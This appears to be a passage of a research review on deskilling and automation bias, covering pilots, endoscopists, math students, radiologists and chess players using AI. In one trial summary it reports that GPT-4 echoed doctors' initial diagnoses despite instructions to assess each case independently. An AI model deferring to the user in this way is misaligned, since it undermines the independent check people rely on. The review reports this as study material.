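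Weaker students may get less from AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the immediate gain was about 0.05 SD for students in the lowest quarter by grades or admissions-test scores, and up to 0.40 SD for some stronger groups. Wu and colleagues found that fuller AI help left a wider gap between stronger and weaker participants than no AI did, and that weaker participants asked for this help earlier and more often. These subgroups are small, but if the pattern holds, the people who would benefit most from a limit would include those who find it hardest to go without AI.

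People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI access had changed, or would have changed, their score on the later test. Students without access estimated a gain of 25 percentage points, while those with access estimated 4. The actual gain was about 5. Some experience with AI on a particular task might therefore help people decide whether to limit it, but experience doesn't always correct such beliefs. In a 2025 study that Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster. The tools made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had worked about 20 percent faster.

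## Skill loss observed in cockpits, clinics and online classrooms

The trials in the previous section lasted a few months at most. An expert who supervises a machine for ten years may lose skills in a different way, but nobody is likely to run a ten-year experiment to test this. Researchers have instead studied people who already work with automation, starting decades before AI assistants existed.

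In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers of automated plants automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to supervise and to take over when the machine fails. But manual skill fades without use, so a machine that rarely fails leaves its operator badly prepared for when it does. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by hand, while their successors may never learn them.

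### Which skills pilots lose

Pilots learn to fly by hand before they spend years supervising automatic systems, and researchers can safely switch those systems off in a simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, and by hand with only the basic instruments.

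The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, pilots using only the basic instruments left their course on 1 of 48 occasions and missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48. With the autopilot on, pilots missed the speed on 4 of 48.

The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight in their heads. In another part of the test, they navigated with radio beacons and charts instead of the computer that normally follows the route. All but one of the 16 could still tune the equipment, but seven misjudged, by two nautical miles or more, the point at which a pilot who can't land must abandon the approach. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight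 is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also made instruments fail after disabling the warnings that would normally alert the crew. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was in time. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots didn't check it against the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half of them did so at least four times.

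An older experiment had a similar result. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' well-learned hand-eye skills had lasted, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognize faults had deteriorated significantly.

The 747 study is weaker evidence of skill loss because it had no earlier measurements of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. The pilots had also practiced some skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp, but none practiced navigating without the computer. But only two sometimes practiced with the steering display off as well, and the group still flew fairly well with both off.

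Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep their navigation skills by closely following what the computer does. Roughly every two minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). If attentive supervision preserves skill, a person might not have to give up the machine. But the study doesn't show whether years of inattention had weakened these pilots' skills or whether they were simply distracted that day. Casner and colleagues also doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

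### Recent practice and long experience

Finer measurements show that manual control fades too. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path while landing by hand. The airline assigned almost all the pilots at random, so the sample wasn't just confident volunteers.

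One study compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flight hours, about 15,000 on average, but averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. By a standard measure of error, the captains' deviations were more than twice as large. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for keeping a license, though a difference that size could be due to chance.

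The captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their recent simulator sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers had practiced manual flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly addressed this problem by testing 126 pilots, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots again flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flight hours or time since flight school. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Ebbatson (2009) had similarly found from flight data that manual flying in the weeks before the test mattered more than total career hours.

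These studies suggest that automation weakens manual control mainly by reducing practice. Short-haul pilots also fly highly automated aircraft, but they take off and land far more often than long-haul pilots. By analogy, a programmer who uses an assistant every day might keep her debugging skills if she debugs by hand often enough.

In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen reports that 30 airline pilots flew basic maneuvers without automation below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that these pilots had rated their own skills higher than their performance justified. People who wait until they feel rusty to practice may therefore wait too long.

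The accountants mentioned at the start of this report likewise discovered what they had forgotten only after their software was gone. In a 2023 case study of an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how this can happen. Reliance on software makes employees and managers complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does, check its output less and neglect their own competence, which makes them rely on it more. One firm can't show how common the pattern is, but the case suggests that managers may be no better than employees at noticing the loss.

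### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most prominent evidence that AI can weaken experts' performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

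In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system's introduction. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

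Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they performed without it afterwards. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. When they used AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, so the AI did not clearly restore detection to its earlier level.

The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the fall. At least two things did change:

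- **Workload:** The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening program, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking.
- **Patients:** The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the fall intact. The adjustment can't cover differences that nobody recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

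The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the four clinics' combined rate had been unusually high in the autumn.

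Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, and that number was not much lower than before. They may instead have become less attentive on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused once they are used to having support. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI help.

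These clinics in effect had AI-free days, one of the commitment devices described earlier, because of the research, but detection still fell. If attention was the problem, scheduling enough unaided work may not be enough to prevent such a decline.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying interpretation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter's writers still recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish study can't test their interpretation because it didn't measure most of those other tasks. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so the doctors seem to have mainly missed less dangerous growths.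 Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Two larger studies have since found no loss. In one of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection rates in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but points out that the study covered one hospital and that developers of the AI system took part in it. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss.

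*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas because a doctor can measure a polyp without waiting for laboratory results.

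| Study | Doctors | Unaided work after AI arrived | Detection without AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days with the AI off | 28.4% → 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | In rooms without AI | No decline over three years |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the clinics removed the AI | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After the clinics removed the AI | 31.9% → 36.3% |

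Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the less experienced doctors' gain. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise, so the study doesn't rule out a modest loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both the Polish and the Norwegian results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so skill might decline during use and recover afterwards. But the Norwegian doctors did no unaided examinations while they had the AI, so nobody knows whether they had lost any skill. The results may also differ because the studies counted different things. If doctors who rely on AI miss mostly tiny growths, a study of larger polyps would not detect the loss.

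*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, questions whether adenoma detection is the right measure. It notes that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI may have drawn their attention to trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so this explanation is uncertain. But a doctor could maintain a good detection rate while getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

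Taken together, these studies make a large, lasting loss among experienced endoscopists look unlikely. A smaller or temporary loss is still possible.

### Millions of records from a mathematics platform

Skills that students never acquire are harder to observe than skills they lose, because there is no earlier level to compare them with. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* by comparing two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but this is harder with a graph problem, where they have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

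If students changed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new curriculum, their time on both kinds of problem should change in much the same way. The researchers therefore measured how the gap between the two changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using this model:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since release)

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that speeds up or slows down all problems in a given quarter. β, which is unrelated to present bias here, is the extra change per quarter in time spent on word problems. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8 percent less time each quarter. Over 11 quarters this compounds to e^(−0.0284 × 11) = 0.73, a reduction of 27 percent. The reduction was 31 percent for high-school students and 9 percent for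 middle-school students, while fifth graders showed no detectable change.

To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from a related test that places college students in mathematics courses. Time on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems when the tests were unsupervised, but didn't fall when they were supervised. This is strong evidence that many students were using AI in the unsupervised tests.

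The evidence that students learned less is much more limited, because it comes from 6,698 supervised answers rather than millions of records. The test includes one randomly chosen extra question in every 30, so that the way the software adapts questions to each student doesn't distort the results. On these extra questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 out of 100 students would otherwise have answered correctly, a drop of that size would leave about 53. The margin of error runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds.

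In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use plausibly explains both this rise and the fall in supervised tests. But the two changes could have separate causes. For example, a decline in students' reading skills could have lowered their scores on supervised word problems, while AI raised their unsupervised scores.

The study also did not follow individual students from practice to test, so it can't show that those who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. It did not observe AI use directly either. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The method will also become less useful as assistants get better at reading graphs and operating a browser, because students will be able to hand over both kinds of problem.

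### What observation adds to experiments

The ALEKS data show how students behave when they haven't been recruited for a study. They can choose to use AI, hide that they use it and use it more each term. A trial that gives people an assistant for 15 minutes can't show whether they will come to depend on it or learn to use it better. It also can't reproduce decades of professional experience like the Polish doctors had.

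A randomized trial can isolate the effect of the AI. Liu and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned who got an assistant in their experiments, so a busy winter or a change in reading ability could not easily explain the results. In observational studies, researchers have to rule out such explanations one at a time.

Hospitals and firms introducing an AI system could choose at random which departments get it first, then regularly test how everyone performs without it. The university trial by Li, Bray and colleagues used a similar waiting period for classes. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in random order.

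### How fast skills fade and return

Nobody has established how much unaided practice it takes to maintain a skill, though the question is old. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that the question is especially pressing in the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform outside training.

How quickly a skill fades probably depends on the skill. Four months without flying weakened pilots' memory for procedures but not their well-learned control of the aircraft. Casner and colleagues conclude that people can maintain hand-eye skills with occasional practice if they learned them well, but need to practice cognitive skills more often. However, a 2011 medical study they cite found that doctors retained a complex procedure for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator.

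The studies of pilots suggest that people who want to keep mostly cognitive skills, such as writing, programming and diagnosis, should practice regularly, but they don't show how much practice is needed. One study compared short-haul first officers, who made about 17 landings a month, with long-haul captains, who made about three. It didn't test anyone in between or record how many of those landings were by hand. Both groups also had four simulator sessions a year, which evidently didn't keep all the captains within the licensing limits.

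There is even less evidence on how quickly a faded skill returns. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, but none of these studies retrained people and timed their recovery. The Norwegian study comes closest. Its experienced doctors did their final examinations about four months, on average, after their AI-assisted ones, so any loss had probably become small by then. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

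People don't always practice when they have the chance. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that imprecise flying will trigger an alert in their airline's monitoring system. An employer that wants its staff to practice without AI may likewise have to accept slower or worse work while they do.

The content of the practice also matters. Seven of the Boeing 747 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the simulated failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults. A programmer who reserves Friday mornings for debugging without AI may have the same problem if she always picks errors she already knows how to fix.

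## Experiments on keeping one's own judgment while using AI

People who could decide correctly alone may still accept an AI's wrong answer. Regular work without AI may not have kept the Polish endoscopists attentive, and it doesn't directly address this problem, because the lapse happens while people are using AI. A more suitable commitment device is to record your own answer before you see the AI's.

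### Measuring deference

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept the wrong advice. This simple count exaggerates the problem, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. A better method is to ask for an answer before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

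| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps their answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

If the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

For numerical answers, researchers often measure reliance by the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift toward the AI's answer. If someone first estimates 40, sees the AI's answer of 60 and settles on 50, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

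Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice is itself a commitment device, so it changes what is being measured. To learn how people behave when they see the advice immediately, researchers need a separate group that doesn't answer first.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the obvious answer is 10.

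In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71 percent when ChatGPT was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong.

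The assistant misled people less often than the 80 percent figure suggests, since many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those on which people never consulted the assistant. If the advice had no effect on those, it led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in about 27 of every 100 consultations.

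People with the assistant were also more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those working alone. An ordinary assistant would probably get far more of these puzzles right, and participants weren't told which answers were correct, so somebody who had found ChatGPT reliable had good reason to trust the assistant. The experiment therefore shows that people often don't check an assistant's answers, but it doesn't show that checking less is a bad policy in ordinary use.

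In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning. Even so, they solved only 46 percent of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64 percent when they worked without it. Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, so it's unclear whether the payment, the feedback or both helped.

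Shaw suspects that surrendering to AI can become a habit. He thinks people who get good results or higher productivity by following AI will keep doing it (Dunham, 2026, *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?*). An experiment with a single session of puzzles can't test whether such a habit forms.

### Doctors with correct and faulty advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, including its real mistakes, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, while the other two did not clearly improve it.

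When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25 to 31 percent of cases if they saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning. If they saw a ranked list, they chose its incorrect top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases, so the list apparently discouraged independent thought. However, GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong in each format, and not always the same ones, so some of the difference may come from the cases. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, and some would have made the same mistakes alone.

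Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

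In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) studied 20 radiology residents as they assessed written breast-imaging cases. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77 percent of cases when the AI estimates were sound, but in 45 percent when they were misleading. Advanced residents were right in 91 percent of cases with sound estimates and 89 percent with misleading ones.

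Teaching people about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough to protect their judgment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional. Doctors given recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those given error-free recommendations.

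### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known early test of procedures for reducing automation bias, in *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed the "cognitive forcing function" from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis interrupts quick, intuitive decisions. They recruited 199 people online, who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

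Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. Others had one of three forcing designs:

- **Answer-first:** People made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Delayed advice:** The suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Advice on request:** The suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

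When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the wrong ingredient it had named 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 percent to 27 percent with the forcing designs, still well below the 49 percent among people with no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

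Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right. With forcing, people apparently resisted some bad advice but also rejected some good advice.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They also trusted the forcing designs a little less and were a little less keen to use them often, though these two differences could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. If people choose systems by how pleasant they are to use, few may choose the design that best protects their judgment.

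Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking on the complete task, which required both finding the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, the gain in finding the right ingredient was similar for people who enjoy such thinking (from 8 to 29 percent) and those who don't (from 9 to 26 percent).

### Answering first, waiting or asking

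Answer-first commitment devices require people to give up only the option of seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. For example, a programming student could write down where she thinks the error is before pasting her code into the assistant. Software can enforce this by hiding the AI's answer until she enters her own, but it can't detect whether she has thought about the problem or typed a guess to get past the screen.

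In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US doctors assess written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group used the AI from the start of each case. The other group first wrote down their own assessment, then gave it to the AI along with the case and received a comparison of their assessment with the AI's. The doctors who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's assessment and 82 percent afterwards. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85 percent, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, they did significantly better than the doctors who answered first, by 9 points.

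Doctors' stubbornness may not be the only reason. The AI also seems to have followed the doctors, despite instructions to assess each case independently first. In 48 percent of sampled cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when it had not seen a doctor's answer. Someone who answers first can avoid this by keeping their answer out of the chat until the AI has given its own.

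This trial used the AI's real advice, which was mostly good, so it provides little evidence about protection against bad advice. Cases took about a minute longer when participants answered first, compared with roughly ten and a half minutes otherwise, but the difference could be due to chance.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent people from deferring to the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates first, then moved about halfway toward the AI's on average. They gave the AI more weight under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but it's too far if the AI is clearly less accurate.

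People can also become attached to their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI (odds ratio 0.58), after accounting for which answers were right. This analysis covered only 27 people and was not planned in advance.

Delays give people time to think but don't ensure that they use it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced 10-second pause improved reliance and accuracy when people's trust in the AI was high. Showing a message for 10 seconds saying that the AI was thinking did not stop people from rejecting good advice. Pauses may therefore be best reserved for people who accept AI advice too readily.

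Showing AI advice only on request is probably the weakest commitment, because people decide whether to look at the moment when looking is easiest. Shaw and Nave's participants and the doctors in Pakistan all had to ask for advice, and wrong answers still misled many of them. Being able to consult an AI may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with that option were less likely to decline to answer a question, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

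Another approach is for the AI to give no advice when it is uncertain. On a set of cases the AI got wrong, clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) diagnosed 63 percent correctly on their own, 53 percent when they saw the AI's advice, and 62 percent when the system withheld uncertain predictions. But withholding also led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present, and it can't help when the AI is confident but wrong.

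### A hundred cases

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with an AI that gets 90 of them right, and she would get 75 right on her own. The benefit of answering first depends on which scans each of them gets wrong. If she would correctly read 6 of the 10 scans that the AI gets wrong, then she would correctly read 69 of the other 90. That leaves 21 scans that only the AI gets right, 6 that only she gets right and 4 that both get wrong.

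| What the doctor does | Own correct answers kept, out of 6 | Good advice rejected, out of 21 | Scans correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 6 | 21 | 75 |
| Accepts every AI answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Answers first and weighs disagreements well | 4 | 2 | 92 |
| Answers first and defends her answers | 5 | 8 | 87 |

Answering first works better than accepting everything the AI says if, when they disagree, she keeps more right answers of her own than wrong ones. The AI is right in 21 of these 27 disagreements and she is right in the other 6, so she must be more than 3.5 times (21/6) as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. She is seven times as likely when she weighs disagreements well, but only about twice as likely when she defends her answers.

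The doctor who defends her answers gets five fewer scans right than the doctor who weighs disagreements well. Researchers who looked only at over-reliance would still prefer the defensive doctor, because bad advice makes her give up only one correct answer, compared with two for the other doctor.

Researchers also don't agree on how often people should accept advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests that researchers use. Under one of them, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the advice is right. The doctor who accepts every answer fails this test, but if she rejected one answer in ten at random to pass it, she would get about 88.5 scans right instead of 90.

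The table counts all errors equally. If the AI's errors include missed cancers and the doctor's are mostly unnecessary follow-up scans, 87 correct answers could be better for patients than 90.

### When deference is rational

When an AI is better than the person using it, accepting its answers may be the sensible choice. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be optimal. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI scored 87 to 90 percent on its own, and doctors who used it did no better.

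*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial comparing pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI, also supports deferring to AI. In 5,264 assisted readings, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right and 32 became less accurate. A procedure that made pathologists more resistant to the AI's advice could easily have blocked more corrections than errors.

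Checking an AI's work helps only where the person's errors differ from the AI's, which limits the usual argument that people still need to check because AI makes mistakes. If the doctor in the example were wrong about all 10 scans that the AI got wrong, checking could not raise her score above 90, and overruling the AI could only lower it. If she were right about all 10, she could score 100 by overruling the AI on only those scans.

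In the pathology trial, pathologists agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis in 93 readings, but in 81 of these they had also been wrong without AI. Giving their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's could have prevented at most the other 12 errors.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found that when doctors disagreed with the AI, consultants were right about 45 percent of the time and junior residents about 33 percent. A consultant therefore has good reason to look again before deferring to the AI. A junior resident needs stronger evidence to overrule it, but always deferring would still be a mistake if the resident could tell which disagreements they were right about.

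People's errors are more likely to differ from the AI's when the two have different information. A doctor who examines a patient may notice something that isn't in the record. Everett and colleagues gave doctors and the AI the same written cases, which removed this advantage.

The more accurate the AI is, the less often disagreeing with it helps. If the AI in the example were right about 98 of the 100 scans and the doctor would catch one of its two errors, it would be right in 24 of 25 disagreements. To be more accurate than the AI alone, she would have to be more than 24 times as likely to stand by a right answer as by a wrong one. She might still want to answer first for practice, or to be ready when the system fails. But these experiments lasted at most about an hour, so they can't show whether the procedure preserves judgment over years.

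Hospitals and firms could keep records to find out whether checking the AI's answers is worthwhile. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Once the correct diagnosis is known, a hospital could count how often its doctors were right to overrule the AI. It could do this for a random sample of cases, so doctors wouldn't always have to decide before seeing the AI's result.

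## Trials that limit access to AI, by design or by personal pledge

A few trials since 2025 have tested whether limiting access to AI protects a skill. They roughly follow the same design, restricting some people's access, leaving it open for others and then testing everyone without AI. In most of them the researchers imposed the limit, so the results are better evidence of whether limits work than of whether people would accept them.

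### Chess players with a button for the best move

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani ran a 12-week trial with 216 chess club members and reported it in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They kept their usual coaching and practiced at home on an app, against a chess program matched to their level. They could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

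The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the two versions of the app. Both alerted players when a position was critical and had a best move to find, but didn't show the move. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. One randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move at any time.

Players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30 percent, while those without the button improved by 64 percent, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks later. Players with the button did better in their training games at first, but the others eventually caught up.

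Players also came to use the button more, from about five times a game in the first week to 11 by the twelfth, or once every three or four moves. The losses came mainly from requests in positions that were difficult for the player but within reach. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. A good rule might therefore forbid help only on problems a learner could probably solve, but she would have to guess which those are before trying them.

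The button gave players both more help and more choice about when to get it, so the trial can't separate their effects. Players might have done just as badly if the app had revealed the same number of moves at times they didn't choose. This matters less to somebody considering a lock than to somebody designing a tutor, because locking the button would remove both the extra help and the choice.

Players with the button also completed 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that alone would have cut a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent, a drop equal to a little under half of the gap. Many players said that pressing the button made training less rewarding. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one told the researchers, "I want to think for myself, not use the button."

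Hamsa Bastani and Poulidis both emphasize that the players knew they were harming their own progress. The evidence comes from surveys and interviews after the training, so some players may have realized it only in hindsight. If they knew at the time, they were sophisticated in the economists' sense and had a reason to want the button locked.

Some players apparently wanted to limit the tips they received. In a blog post about the trial, Mirjam Sophia Glessmer (2026) notes that the researchers asked players which kind of tips they would prefer in future training. Among those who had used the button, 40 percent chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. That is stricter than the version that had worked best, since it would also remove the alerts. But the question was hypothetical, so nobody had to train under the rule they picked.

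Having the button did much less harm to players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, though it still did some. It harmed stronger players no less than weaker ones, so experts may have as much use for a lock as beginners do.

Glessmer adds that both groups improved more than club members who did not take part. Participants may have been keener to begin with, but the comparison gives no sign that even the version with the button was worse than no app.

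### A tutor locked for ten minutes

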